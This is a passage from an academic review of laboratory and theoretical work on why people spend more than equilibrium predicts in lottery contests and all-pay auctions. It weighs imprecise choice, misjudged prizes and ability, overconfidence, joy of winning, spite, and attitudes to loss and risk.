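Some participants also saw, after each round, what every other choice would have earned them. With this information, play came significantly closer to equilibrium in the version without risk than in the other three. Average choices matched equilibrium only when participants had the information and faced no risk. In a share contest without the information, they spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. A model in which people repeat choices that have paid well explained most of this, but a taste for winning and distorted perceptions of probability helped explain the differences among the risky versions.

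This is good evidence for slow learning. But information about other choices both reduces noise and spares participants the arithmetic, so the result cannot show whether people failed to notice their errors or could not work out what to do instead.

### Costlier errors and clearer rules

If people overspend because errors lose them little money, they should overspend less when errors lose them more. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014) tested this in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*. In each of 30 rounds, players competed in new groups of four for a prize of 80 francs. The prize either went to one player by lottery or was shared in proportion to effort. The cost of effort was either one franc a unit (linear) or the effort squared, divided by 30 (convex). The equilibrium effort is 15 in all four combinations.

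The convex cost makes excess effort much more expensive. When the three rivals each spend 15, doubling one's own effort from 15 to 30 lowers the expected payoff by 3 francs under the linear cost and by 10.5 under the convex one. Each version had 36 participants:

| Version | Mean effort | Standard deviation | Precision λ | Fit of quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, linear cost | 26.2 | 24.1 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
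| Share, linear cost | 23.0 | 20.0 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Lottery, convex cost | 29.0 | 18.6 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Share, convex cost | 17.7 | 8.6 | 2.49 | 0.96 |

(The last two columns use only the second half of the rounds, to leave out early learning.)

A convex cost of effort, which made errors more expensive, reduced excess effort when the prize was shared, but not when one player won it by lottery. In the lottery, average effort was slightly higher under the convex cost, though the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in the convex-cost lottery spent an average of 39.4 francs on effort, compared with 7.5 in equilibrium.

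A convex cost also makes small efforts very cheap, which may explain this. In the linear lottery, 8 of the 36 participants spent less than 1 in most of the later rounds, effectively staying out. In the convex lottery, most participants chose between 20 and 30. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the cheap small efforts drew in people who would otherwise have stayed out, and that this offset the restraint on the highest spenders.

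Taking the lottery out of the contest removes the luck that hides the cost of errors, but also the risk and the experience of being the only winner. Chowdhury and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these effects. Their experiment therefore shows that the lottery matters, but not how much of its effect comes from imprecise choice.

Explaining a game better is another way to test whether people choose badly because it confuses them. To show that explanation matters, Masiliūnas cites an experiment that presented a contest as a raffle. Its 192 participants, half in England and half in the United States, played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four for a prize of 160 pence, with an equilibrium effort of 30. Half read the usual instructions, with a formula for the chance of winning. The others bought numbered tickets at a penny each and saw the number of the winning ticket. The rules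 and payoffs were identical in both versions.

In the first round, participants given the formula spent an average of 71.1 and those given tickets 56.8. Over all 30 rounds the averages were 51.7 and 40.7, so the tickets cut the excess from 72 per cent to 36 per cent of the equilibrium effort. Half of the excess in the usual design may therefore come from how experimenters explain the contest. The tickets might also have changed what participants expected of one another, which the experiment did not measure. But whatever participants expected of their rivals, spending more than 40 could not maximise their expected earnings. Participants given the formula spent well above that on average, so they must have been choosing imprecisely or wanting something besides the prize money.

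### Step-by-step reasoning in all-pay contests

Wrong beliefs can explain far more behaviour in an all-pay auction than in a lottery contest. But the level-k model explains little in an all-pay auction where two players compete for the same prize of 100. A level-0 rival who bids uniformly at random between 0 and 100 behaves exactly like the equilibrium rival, so every bid in that range earns a level-1 player zero on average. The model then needs an extra rule to predict which bid that player picks.

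For a sharper test, Rasooly (2021), in *Going... going... wrong*, gave each bidder a private value for the prize, drawn at random from 0 to 100. The 84 participants, all Oxford students, each faced one opponent at a time. Against an opponent who bids at random, one more point of effort raises the chance of winning by 1/101, which is worth less than a point even to someone who values the prize at 100. A level-1 bidder therefore bids 0. A level-2 bidder bids 1 to beat that, and a level-3 bidder bids 2, except when the prize is worth almost nothing to them.

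Actual bids averaged 45 per cent of the average value. The level-k prediction was typically off by 19.8 points and the equilibrium prediction by 13.3, even though each bid was compared with whichever of levels 1 to 3 fitted it best. The level-k model could match the bids only if people reasoned 30 to 35 steps. The cognitive hierarchy model did no better. Rasooly found nearly the same results in a second auction, in which only the winner paid and half of all bids were cancelled at random.

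Three other results make it hard to rescue the model by adjusting it:

- Allowing only bids in multiples of five should have raised bids about fivefold, because each step of reasoning adds one step on the bidding scale. In the all-pay auction they rose only from 45 to 50 per cent of the average value.
- The number of steps that best fitted a person's bids had no relation to the number that person used in a simple game designed to reveal step-by-step reasoning.
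- When participants explained their bids, only two mentioned reasoning about the opponent's strategy.

Bidding zero would have been the best response to the bids these participants made, so accurate beliefs and a wish for money cannot alone explain their bids.

Rasooly suggests that the level-k model fails here because bidders have no obvious first guess about what a thoughtless rival would do, and because the best response is hard to calculate. The model has worked well in simpler games. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2012) concluded from two other families of games that level-k reasoning is one of many rules of thumb, and that only some strategic settings trigger it.

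Step-by-step reasoning fitted a little better in an elimination contest that Amegashie, Cadsby and Song ran with groups of four and eight (*Competitive Burnout*, 2005). Each participant had 50 tokens a round. The two highest bidders in the first stage went on to the second, where they could spend only what they had left, and the higher bidder won the prize. Everyone paid their bids in both stages and kept any unused tokens.

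A player in a group of eight has to beat at least six of seven rivals to reach the second stage. If the rivals bid at random, the second-highest of their bids averages 37.5, compared with 25 in a group of four. Amegashie and colleagues also took the second stage into account and calculated that anyone who reasons at least one step should bid 40 in a group of eight and 29 in a group of four. Equilibrium allows almost any common bid in the first stage, including all 50 tokens.

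In the first round, bids averaged about 25 in both group sizes, as random choice would produce. In the second round, the average stayed at 24.5 in groups of four and rose to 33.5 in groups of eight, in the direction the model predicts. From the third round on, however, the average bid among participants who competed in groups of eight was above 40 in 94 per cent of cases, higher than the model allows for anyone who reasons. By the last round, they were bidding nearly all their tokens. Amegashie and colleagues had expected the model to matter less once people had watched their rivals, because it does not include learning.

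Anderson, Goeree and Holt showed in 1998 that if players in an all-pay auction choose imprecisely, as in a quantal response equilibrium, total effort rises with the number of players. In the Nash equilibrium, total effort equals the prize on average however many compete. The quantal response prediction fits the excess effort that experimenters find in all-pay auctions with more than two players.

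### Whether noise can explain anything

Critics of quantal response models say that these models can fit almost any behaviour. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008 that this is true if the modeller may choose any pattern of errors, in which case a good fit would not be evidence that people make errors.

The usual version is more restrictive. In a lottery contest, the gain from one more unit of effort falls as effort rises, whatever the rivals do. The expected payoff therefore has a single peak, and Lim and colleagues proved that the predicted distribution of efforts must also have a single peak, at the best response to the rivals' actual behaviour. A group of similar players whose efforts clustered around two amounts would contradict the model.

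The model can also fail in practice. In the convex lottery that Chowdhury and colleagues ran, it predicts that the most common effort will be below 15. The best response to three rivals who spend 29 each is only about 11, yet most participants chose between 20 and 30, a pattern that no value of λ can produce.

The model also does fairly well when the same λ is used for different contests. Lim and colleagues fitted one value to all three group sizes and got a fit of 0.855, compared with 0.875 to 0.914 when each size had its own. Statistical tests reject equal precision across the three sizes, but a single value still accounts for most of the pattern.

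A harder problem is that nobody can predict λ in advance. It varied 25-fold across the four versions of the contest in the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that no theory underlies it. λ also falls whenever something other than expected money influences choices, so in such a model a participant who values winning looks the same as one who calculates badly. Nor do random errors explain why participants in experiments often copy the effort they expect from their rival.

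## The view that players misjudge prizes, costs or their own chances

Players who reason well and choose carefully will still exert the wrong amount of effort if they misjudge what the prize is worth to themselves or their rival, what effort costs, or how good they are at competing. In a lottery contest between two equals, misjudging the rival's prize or overrating one's own skill lowers effort. Overvaluing one's own prize raises effort, possibly above V/4, where V is the prize's true value.

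Errors about costs can be treated as errors about prizes. A player who pays 2 for each unit of effort and competes for a prize of 100 has the same incentives as one who pays 1 and competes for a prize of 50. Underestimating one's own costs therefore has the same effect as overvaluing one's own prize, and misjudging a rival's costs has the same effect as misjudging the rival's prize.

### The rival's prize

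Suppose a player values the prize at V, believes that the rival values it at W, and assumes that both of them know this. The player then expects the equilibrium of a contest with unequal prizes. In general form, the player's own effort in that equilibrium is

V²W/(V + W)²,

a formula that Sui (2007), in *Rent-Seeking Contests with Private Values and Resale*, credits to Nti. With V = 100, a player who thinks the rival's prize is worth 200 expects the rival to spend 44.4, and is discouraged. A player who thinks it is worth 50 expects only 11.1, and relaxes. Both spend 22.2 instead of the 25 that equals spend. If they are wrong by a factor of four in either direction, they spend 16.

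The formula gives the highest effort when W equals V, so either error lowers effort when the players are equal. An error can raise effort only when the prizes are unequal. A player with a prize of 100 should spend 22.2 against a rival whose prize is 50, but will spend 25 if they mistake the rival for an equal.

Overestimating and underestimating the rival's prize also have the same effect on average spending in a two-player all-pay auction. When both players know the prize is worth 100 to each of them, each spends 50 on average. A player who thinks the rival's prize is worth 200 expects to be the weaker side. In equilibrium the weaker side spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks any amount up to 100 with equal probability, which averages 25. A player who thinks the rival's prize is worth 50 never needs to spend more than 50, picks any amount up to that with equal probability, and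 also averages 25.

All of this assumes that the player thinks the rival sees the two prizes in the same way. A player who doubts this can expect almost any effort from the rival, subject only to the ceilings derived earlier.

### Prizes that only their owners know

Outside the laboratory, competitors often know what a prize is worth to them and can only guess what it is worth to a rival. Malueg and Yates (2004), in *Rent Seeking With Private Values*, modelled a lottery contest in which each of two players has either a low value L or a high value H and knows only their own. In equilibrium each spends the same fraction of their own value. If σ is the probability that the two values are the same, that fraction is

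σ/4 + (1 − σ) × LH/(L + H)².

If values are either 50 or 100 and a rival has an even chance of sharing a player's value, each player spends 23.6 per cent of their own value, which is 11.8 for a low-value player and 23.6 for a high-value player. These amounts equal the averages of what each would spend after learning the rival's value. A high-value player, for example, would spend 25 against another high-value player and 22.2 against a low-value one. Keeping values private therefore leaves average effort unchanged in this model. Players never spend more than a quarter of their value, and Malueg and Yates found that effort falls as the two values become more likely to differ or lie further apart.

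*Contests with private costs* (Ryvkin, 2010) shows that, with more than two players, high-cost players still spend less when costs are private than when they are public, but low-cost players may spend more or less. A likely reason is that equally matched players in larger groups each spend less than V/4, so a strong player has room to spend more when it learns that some rivals are probably weak.

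If misjudging a rival's prize caused excess effort, there should be more of it when players cannot see that prize. Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista, in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, ran a lottery contest that allows this comparison, although their players moved one after the other. The 176 participants played 30 rounds in changing pairs, with 1,000 points to spend in each. Some pairs both had a prize of 500. Others had prizes drawn at random between 100 and 900, which both could see or which each saw only for themselves. These are the average efforts in the last 15 rounds:

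| Prizes | First mover: equilibrium | First mover: observed | Second mover: equilibrium | Second mover: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, known to both | 125 | 251 | 125 | 208 |
| Unequal, known to both | 138 | 243 | 89 | 208 |
| Unequal, private | 128 | 240 | 104 | 198 |

Hiding the rival's prize made almost no difference to what people spent. First movers seem to have followed a simple rule of spending about half of their own value. The ceiling of V/4 does not apply to them, because a first mover's effort can lead the second mover to spend less. But when both prizes are known, a first mover in equilibrium never spends more than half of their own value, and spends half only when the rival's prize is worth exactly half as much as their own. First movers with a prize of 500 spent half of it even when they knew that the rival's prize was also 500, so they cannot have been misjudging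 the rival's prize.

All-pay auctions with private values produce excess effort too. *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information* (Noussair and Silver, 2006) found that bidders paid significantly more in total than equilibrium predicts, and more than in auctions where only the winner pays. They moved closer to equilibrium with experience. In Rasooly's all-pay auction, bids averaged 45 per cent of the average value, compared with a third in equilibrium.

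### One's own prize

Overvaluing one's own prize has a much larger effect because it raises the maximum effort worth making. If two players both see a prize of 100 as worth 130, each spends 32.5. Equilibrium effort generally rises in proportion to the perceived value.

If only one player overvalues the prize, the other spends less. If one player thinks the prize is worth 200, the other correctly thinks it is worth 100, and each knows the other's valuation, they spend 44.4 and 22.2. The total is 66.7, rather than the 50 they would spend if both valued the prize correctly. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011) modelled overconfidence as underestimating one's own cost of effort, and likewise found that the overconfident player's effort rises by more than the rational rival's falls.

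In principle, overvaluing the prize could explain any amount of excess effort. This explanation is easy to check in the group-size experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy, because we can use the equilibrium formula to calculate how large players would have had to think the prize was to exert the average effort. The real prize was 1,000.

| Players | Average effort | Perceived prize that would explain it |
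|---|---|---|
| 2 | 325 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 302 | 1,611 |
| 9 | 326 | 3,301 |

No single overvaluation of the prize fits all three groups, because people would have to value the same ten dollars at thirteen in a pair and at thirty-three in a group of nine. People also seem unlikely to misjudge a stated sum of cash, although a person who enjoys winning would behave the same way as one who overvalues the prize.

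Players have more room for error when nobody knows exactly what a prize is worth, even if it is worth the same to everyone, like an oil field before drilling. If players with higher estimates spend more, the winner tends to be someone whose estimate was too high, and a sensible player allows for that before spending. In the all-pay auctions of *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests*, participants often failed to do so. When the prize had a component worth the same to everyone, they often spent more than the prize was worth on average to a winner, which guaranteed them an expected loss.

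A player may also count on selling the prize. Suppose a licence is worth 50 to one firm and 100 to the other. If the firms cannot trade, they spend 11.1 and 22.2. Sui shows that if the winner can name the resale price, both firms spend 25, because the licence is now worth 100 to either firm. A firm that expected to name the price, and then found that the buyer would name it, would have spent more than twice what it should, even if it had predicted the rival's effort correctly.

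Boudreau, Menietti and Lakhani, in *Payoffs in Contests*, ran an online field experiment with public tournaments, in which doing well can also impress others. Competitors tended to undervalue small prizes and overvalue large ones. They also placed substantial value on taking part, beyond the prizes.

### Why selection might favour overvaluing

*On the evolution of prize perceptions in contests* (Boudreau and Shunda, 2012) concludes that in small populations evolution does not remove the tendency to overvalue prizes, although one might expect experience or evolution to correct an error that lowers earnings. In its model, players respond sensibly to the prize they perceive, and the perceptions that spread are those whose holders earn the most real money.

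In the earlier example, the player who sees a prize of 200 wins two times in three against the rival who correctly sees 100. The first player earns 66.7 − 44.4 = 22.2 on average, and the rival earns 33.3 − 22.2 = 11.1. Each would have earned 25 if both had seen the prize correctly, so the error lowers the first player's earnings by 2.8 and the rival's by 13.9. In a population of two, selection favours whoever earns more, so the error spreads.

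Overvaluing the prize stops spreading once both players perceive it as worth twice its real value. If the prize is really worth 100, each then spends 50 and earns nothing, and a player who perceives a higher or lower value earns less than the other. When a whole population of n players competes for one prize, the stable perception is n/(n − 1) times its real value V. Each player then spends V/n, so together they spend the full value of the prize.

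In contests that reward a lead more strongly than the lottery does, selection can push total effort above the prize. Leininger explains in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that this can happen under evolutionary stability but not in any Nash equilibrium in fixed efforts. If efforts are raised to the power 1.5 before the draw, for example, two players competing for a prize of 100 each end up spending 75. In *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) extended the argument to contests where players do not know who will turn up. They found that selection still favours more effort than in Nash equilibrium, and more frequent entry when players choose whether to enter at a cost.

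The argument explains the laboratory results poorly. The factor n/(n − 1) falls from 2 in a pair to 1.125 in a group of nine, while the overvaluation needed to fit Lim and colleagues' data rises from 1.3 to 3.3. A fixed factor does not fit the data either, even if evolution set it long ago in groups of some other size.

### Distorted chances

A player may know the prize and still give the wrong weight to the chance of winning it. Many people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Baharad and Nitzan (2008), in *Contest Efforts in Light of Behavioural Considerations*, show that such distortions can make players spend less than equilibrium predicts in contests with few players, but can also push total spending above the value of the prize.

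Players respond to how much one more unit of effort seems to raise their chance of winning, so equilibrium effort is multiplied by the slope of the probability weighting curve at the actual chance, 1/n. The curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in the middle, so extra effort seems to achieve little in a two-player contest, where the chance is one half.

Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve of this shape to people's choices between gambles in 1992. With that curve, equilibrium effort in a lottery contest is 51 per cent of the usual amount with two players, 57 per cent with four and 86 per cent with nine. It exceeds the usual amount only with twelve or more players. The experiments that found excess effort mostly used much smaller groups, so this distortion makes their results harder to explain. It also cannot explain why people overspend in share contests, where there are no probabilities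 to distort.

### One's own ability

People who think they are good at winning contests are often the most likely to enter them. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris argue that such people seldom misjudge the prize or the cost of effort, but overrate what their effort achieves. In their model, a player who exerts effort x acts as if it were λx, where λ > 1, and judges rivals' effort correctly. The player's perceived chance of winning is λx/(λx + Y), where Y is the rivals' total effort.

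One more unit of effort then seems to add λVY/(λx + Y)² to expected winnings, and the player stops when this falls to 1. If all n players share the same bias, Y is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = Vλ(n − 1)/(λ + n − 1)².

Without bias (λ = 1) this is the usual (n − 1)V/n². Effort rises with λ until λ reaches n − 1, where it equals V/4, and falls after that. Mild overconfidence makes a player with poor odds feel that effort is worthwhile, but strong overconfidence makes the player feel safe enough to save money. With two players λ is above n − 1 from the start, so any overconfidence lowers effort. For a prize of 100:

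| Players | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 24 | 22.2 | 16 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 25 | 22.2 |
| 5 | 16 | 19.8 | 22.2 | 25 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 16 | 22.2 |

Four players together spend at most the whole prize, which happens at λ = 3. Five players together spend more than the prize once λ passes about 1.53, when each thinks their chance of winning is nearly 28 per cent but it is really 20. In larger groups, an even smaller bias pushes total spending above the prize.

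Dividing the top and bottom of the perceived chance by λ gives x/(x + Y/λ). An overconfident player therefore behaves exactly like one who judges their own effort correctly but thinks that rivals spend only 1/λ of what they actually spend. This is why the ceiling of V/4 still holds. Overconfidence can also sustain excess effort in larger groups even after players have seen what their rivals spend. In the earlier example of five players who each spent 25, anyone who saw the other four spend 100 in total should have stopped competing. With λ = 4, each player responds to that 100 as if it were 25, and so keeps spending 25.

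Overconfidence also draws people into contests. Suppose each potential competitor for a prize of 100 could earn 10 by staying out. Three unbiased players would enter, since each can expect to earn 11.1, while a fourth entrant would reduce that to 6.25. If λ is 2, five players enter, and each again expects 11.1, but they spend 22.2 each and lose 2.2 on average. A sixth player who judged the contest correctly would spend nothing, because the five already spend more than the prize is worth. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that greater overconfidence always brings more entrants.

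When overconfident and unbiased players of equal ability compete in groups of three or more, the overconfident ones spend more than the unbiased ones only if λ is below (n − 1)². If the overconfident players are less able but believe they are as able as the rest, they always spend less than the abler players, though more than they would if they knew their true ability.

In the standard lottery experiment, a computer draws the winner and a unit of effort counts the same whoever spends it, so an overconfident participant would have to believe they were lucky. Even then, overconfidence, like other beliefs, could not explain average efforts above V/4, such as those in Lim and colleagues' groups. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris themselves conclude that overconfidence cannot explain excess effort with two players, and they propose laboratory tests that vary confidence and group size.

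### When an early win feeds overconfidence

A win is evidence of ability, so a player's overconfidence may change as a contest proceeds. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, model four players in two semifinals and a final. Three are incumbents of known ability, and the fourth is a newcomer who may be better or worse than they are but overestimates the probability of being better.

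Suppose a strong newcomer beats an incumbent two times in three, and a weak newcomer one time in three, when newcomer and incumbent spend the same. If the true probability of being strong is 10 per cent and the newcomer believes it is 30, a win should raise these figures to 18 and 46, so the gap between belief and truth grows from 20 points to 28. If the true probability is 70 per cent and the newcomer believes it is 90, a win should raise them to 82 and 95, and the gap shrinks to 12. An early win therefore increases overconfidence among newcomers who are probably weak and reduces it among those who are probably strong.

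In the final, an overconfident newcomer spends more than the incumbent only if the newcomer's two possible abilities, measured against the incumbent's ability of 1, multiply to less than 1. If they are 0.25 and 2, for example, a strong newcomer would face a fairly even contest and a weak one a lopsided contest. A newcomer who overrates the chance of being strong therefore also overrates how much effort matters. But spending more than a quarter of the prize is not worthwhile in either contest, so it is not worthwhile for a newcomer who is unsure which one it is.

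In the semifinal the newcomer competes for a place in the final, and an overconfident newcomer overvalues that place. Because this error about ability leads the newcomer to misjudge the prize, it can raise effort without the usual limit. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that a newcomer who is probably weak but sufficiently overconfident exerts more effort in the semifinal than the incumbent, whereas an unbiased newcomer would exert less. When the two possible abilities multiply to exactly 1, overconfidence also raises the newcomer's real chance of winning the whole contest.

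### Misperceptions that survive correct forecasts

In these overconfidence models, players misjudge their own ability but correctly predict their rivals' efforts. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris assume that each player knows how the others see themselves, thinks they are mistaken, and regards their own view as correct. Each can therefore predict the others' efforts exactly. Five players with λ = 2 each spend 22.2 and correctly expect the other four to spend 88.9 in total. Their efforts depart only from the equilibrium for players who judge themselves correctly.

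The assumption has some support from psychology. Pronin and colleagues (2002) found that people recognise biases in others more readily than in themselves. In a survey by Libby and Rennekamp (2012), experienced financial managers thought other managers were likely to be overconfident but did not see overconfidence in themselves. By contrast, almost all participants in a laboratory experiment by Ludwig and Nafziger (2011) believed that other people were unbiased.

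These players would also misjudge one another's efforts if each of the five thought the others were unbiased and would spend the ordinary equilibrium amount of 16. Each would expect the other four to spend 64 in total, discount that to 32, and spend 24.6. The group would spend 123, compared with 111 if the players knew each other's biases and 80 if nobody were biased.

Experience should correct a wrong forecast of rivals' effort faster than it corrects overconfidence. A player who expects rivals to spend 64 and sees them spend 98 can correct that forecast after one round. A player who misjudges a rival's prize will usually notice in the same way, because the rival's effort will not match it. But an overconfident player who forecasts effort correctly can detect the error only from how often they win. If they expect to win one contest in three but win one in five, it takes about 36 rounds for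 the gap to reach twice its standard error.

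## The view that players want more than the prize money

In a lottery contest, no belief about a rival's effort justifies spending more than V/4, a quarter of the prize's value, if a player cares only about money. Yet people often spend more. One explanation is that players also care about things that the theory leaves out of the payoffs and experimenters cannot control. A player who enjoys winning, or likes to see a rival lose, may have a good reason to spend more than V/4.

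This view has some advantages over the idea that players choose imprecisely. People usually learn to avoid expensive errors, but someone who wants to win for its own sake might accept the losses that the nine-player groups in the experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy kept making. Random errors should also vary from one decision to the next, whereas high effort seems to be a habit of particular people. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) had the same participants play a contest that the best performer won, a lottery contest and a share contest. Those who exerted more effort in one type also exerted more in another, even after allowing for other influences. Cason and colleagues separately measured each person's taste for winning, and those with a stronger taste exerted more effort in all three types.

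### Joy of winning and spite

A player who values winning itself at w, on top of the prize money V, competes as if the prize were worth V + w, so the earlier results hold with V + w in place of V. Two such players each spend (V + w)/4 in equilibrium, which is also the most that either could rationally spend under any belief about the rival.

A spiteful player subtracts s times the rival's payoff from their own. If the player spends x, the rival spends y and the player's chance of winning is p, the player wants to maximise

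pV − x − s[(1 − p)V − y] = p(1 + s)V − x − sV + sy.

The last two terms do not depend on the player's own effort. The player therefore competes as if the prize were worth (1 + s)V, because winning also keeps it from the rival. Two equally spiteful players each spend (1 + s)V/4. If s is 1, they care only about the gap between their payoffs, and together they spend the whole prize. If s is negative, each values the other's payoff and spends less than V/4.

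An experiment in Sheremeta's *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* (2016) gives a sense of how strong these motives would have to be. In the experiment, 184 students played a two-player lottery contest once, for a prize of $8, and could spend up to $10. In equilibrium each player spends $2, but the students spent $3.62 on average, and 79 per cent spent more than $2. Half the prize was a common choice among the students, and a common answer among the academics whom Sheremeta asked about such contests at seminars.

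Equilibrium effort is (8 + w)/4, so an equilibrium effort of $4 requires a w of $8, meaning that players value winning for its own sake as much as the prize. Alternatively, it requires an s of 1, meaning that players are as pleased when the rival loses a dollar as when they gain one themselves. The actual average of $3.62 requires a w of about $6.50 or an s of 0.81. A player who spends the full $10 must value winning itself at $32 or more.

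The two motives have the same effect in a single lottery contest, but not when the contest changes:

| Contest between two equal players | Effort with joy of winning w | Effort with spite s |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for a prize of V | (V + w)/4 | (1 + s)V/4 |
| Lottery for a prize of 2V | (2V + w)/4 | (1 + s)V/2 |
| Prize of V shared in proportion to effort | V/4 | (1 + s)V/4 |
| Lottery with no prize | w/4 | 0 |

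Sharing the prize removes the joy of winning because nobody wins outright, but a spiteful player still gains by leaving the rival a smaller share. In the linear-cost versions of the experiment by Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, about 70 per cent of the excess over equilibrium effort remained when participants shared the prize. Either spite or imprecise choice could explain this.

The convex-cost versions of that experiment are harder to explain with either motive. A motive that works like a larger prize has less effect when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If it raises effort by 75 per cent in the linear-cost lottery, it should raise effort by only about 32 per cent under the convex cost, from 15 to 19.8. Participants in the convex-cost lottery spent 29.0.

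No single amount of joy of winning fits both the small and the large groups that Lim and colleagues studied, and the idea that players overvalue the prize has the same problem. Players may enjoy beating eight people more than beating one, and Sheremeta's survey of contest experiments allows joy of winning to depend on the number of rivals. But no theory predicts how fast it should grow. Spite fits the data even less well if players divide it equally among their rivals, because each rival then matters less as the group grows. A level of spite that explains the excess effort in pairs would raise effort by only about 4 per cent in groups of nine, where the excess was largest.

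### Spending money on no prize

If people enjoy winning, some should pay to win even when there is no prize. Sheremeta tested this in 2010. Groups of four played 30 rounds for a prize of 120, then a last contest for a prize of 0, in which they still had to pay for their effort. More than 40 per cent spent something. Those who spent more in this last contest had also tended to spend more in the earlier rounds (correlation 0.31). Several later experiments replicated these results. In the 2016 experiment, 47 per cent of the students spent money on a prize of $0, and the correlation with their effort for the $8 prize was again 0.31.

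People might also spend money on an empty prize because they are bored or confused, or because they think the experimenter expects them to enter a number. Boredom cannot be the whole explanation, since the students in the 2016 experiment had played only one contest before the one with no prize. Confusion probably explains some of the spending. Students who answered more questions about the rules correctly spent less on the empty prize, but the correlation was weak (−0.16), and Sheremeta concludes that the no-prize contest measures both confusion and a taste for winning.

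A more serious problem is that the measured taste for winning explains little of the excess. In the joy-of-winning model, two equal players each spend w/4 on the empty prize and exceed the equilibrium effort for a real prize by the same amount. A student who spent a dollar more on the empty prize should therefore have spent about a dollar more on the $8 prize, but the difference was 21 cents. Students who spent nothing on the empty prize still spent about $3.43 on the real one. At least 32 per cent of the students spent more than $2 on the real prize and nothing on the empty one.

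A single choice is a noisy measure of a person's tastes, and the noise makes the link look weaker than it is. It also seems plausible that people enjoy winning only when there is a prize, in which case a contest with no prize cannot measure that enjoyment. If the enjoyment is proportional to the prize, it has the same effect on effort in a lottery contest as spite does.

### Rivalry

Herrmann and Orzen (2008), in *The appearance of homo rivalis*, show that a concern for fairness could in theory explain excess effort. But they conclude from their experiment, which recorded how participants responded to each possible effort by a rival, that the real motive is spite.

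Other evidence points to a social motive. Mago and colleagues found that contestants spent less when they could see photographs of one another, although the photographs changed neither the prize nor the odds. They estimated that 67 per cent of participants wanted to earn more than the others in their group, and that 51 per cent enjoyed winning for its own sake. But the photographs may also have led contestants to expect less aggressive rivals.

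But people seem much less spiteful when they are not competing. In the 2016 experiment, the students also made twelve choices about how to divide money with a stranger. In one, they could either take $3 and give the stranger $3, or take $2.50 and leave the stranger only $1. Anyone with an s above 0.25 should choose the second option, and only 5 per cent did. If everyone had an s of 0.25, the average effort in the contest would have been $2.50, but it was $3.62. Even students who would not reduce the stranger's money when their own stayed the same spent more than $3.50 on average in the contest.

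A defender of the spite explanation can reply that a stranger in a sharing task is not an opponent, and that competing is what makes people spiteful. But if spite appears only in contests, it can be measured only by the effort it is supposed to explain. Choices in the sharing task do have some connection with behaviour in the contest, as the 17 per cent who took a dollar from the stranger at no cost to themselves spent $4.13 on average in the contest, compared with $3.52 for the rest.

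### Inequality, losses and risk

About a fifth of the students turned down an extra 50 cents for themselves because the stranger would have gained more. They may have been averse to inequality rather than spiteful. In a standard model that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999, a person loses α in satisfaction for every dollar they are behind someone else, and β for every dollar they are ahead. If two equal players in a lottery contest care in this way about what each has after the draw, and d stands for α − β, each spends

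V(1 + d)/(4 + 2d).

Players who dislike being behind more than being ahead (d > 0) spend more than V/4, and those who dislike being ahead more spend less. With a prize of $8, each player spends $2.67 if d is 1. But effort cannot reach V/2 however large d is, because a loser who has spent more ends up further behind. An average of $3.62 would require a d of about 8.5, which means players would have to mind being a dollar behind at least 8.5 times as much as losing a dollar. Aversion to inequality can therefore explain some excess effort, but probably not this much.

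Loss aversion, by contrast, reduces predicted spending. If players give losses λ times as much weight as gains, where λ is greater than 1, two equal players competing for a prize of V each spend V/(3 + λ). With λ = 2 and a prize of $8, that is $1.60. In the 2016 experiment, 96 per cent of the students were loss-averse, and the more loss-averse ones spent slightly less, but even the most loss-averse averaged more than $3. Kong (2008) also found that more loss-averse people spent less, but found excess effort at every degree of loss aversion.

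Loss aversion may explain why some people spend little, but it makes average spending harder to explain. Players who weigh losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) would have to value winning itself at about $10 to spend $3.62, compared with $6.50 for players who weigh them equally.

Risk aversion usually lowers effort too. Cason and colleagues found that more risk-averse participants exerted less effort in all three types of contest, and that the effect was weaker when participants shared the prize. In the 2016 experiment, two thirds of the students were risk-averse, but risk aversion was almost unrelated to effort. *Contests as Selection Mechanisms* predicts that in a two-player contest, becoming more risk-averse reduces a player's chance of winning unless that player already has a large enough advantage.

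Schmidt, Shupp and Walker tested whether differences in risk attitudes could explain individual behaviour. They compared three contests that are equivalent for risk-neutral players but usually not for others. No distribution of risk attitudes could make the behaviour they observed an equilibrium. When they also allowed for imprecise choice, as in quantal response equilibrium, they got patterns very close to those they had observed.

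### Testing the explanations together

Most experiments test one explanation at a time, so they cannot show whether two measures reflect the same thing. To avoid this, Sheremeta had the same students complete all eight parts of the 2016 experiment. After the contest for $8, they guessed their rival's effort, played the contest with no prize, divided money with a stranger, and made choices that revealed biases and attitudes to risk and loss. They then took a short mathematics test and a short cognitive reflection test.

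The cognitive reflection test has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Sheremeta treats a low score as a sign of impulsiveness.

This table gives the change in effort, in dollars, that went with a one-unit increase in each measure:

| Measure | Alone or with similar measures | With all measures included |
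|---|---|---|
| Each dollar the student expected the rival to spend | +0.31 | +0.28 |
| Each question about the rules answered correctly | −0.49 | −0.29 |
| Each loss-averse choice | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Each dollar spent on the empty prize | +0.21 | +0.07 |
| Each competitive choice when dividing money | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Each puzzle solved | −0.58 | −0.43 |

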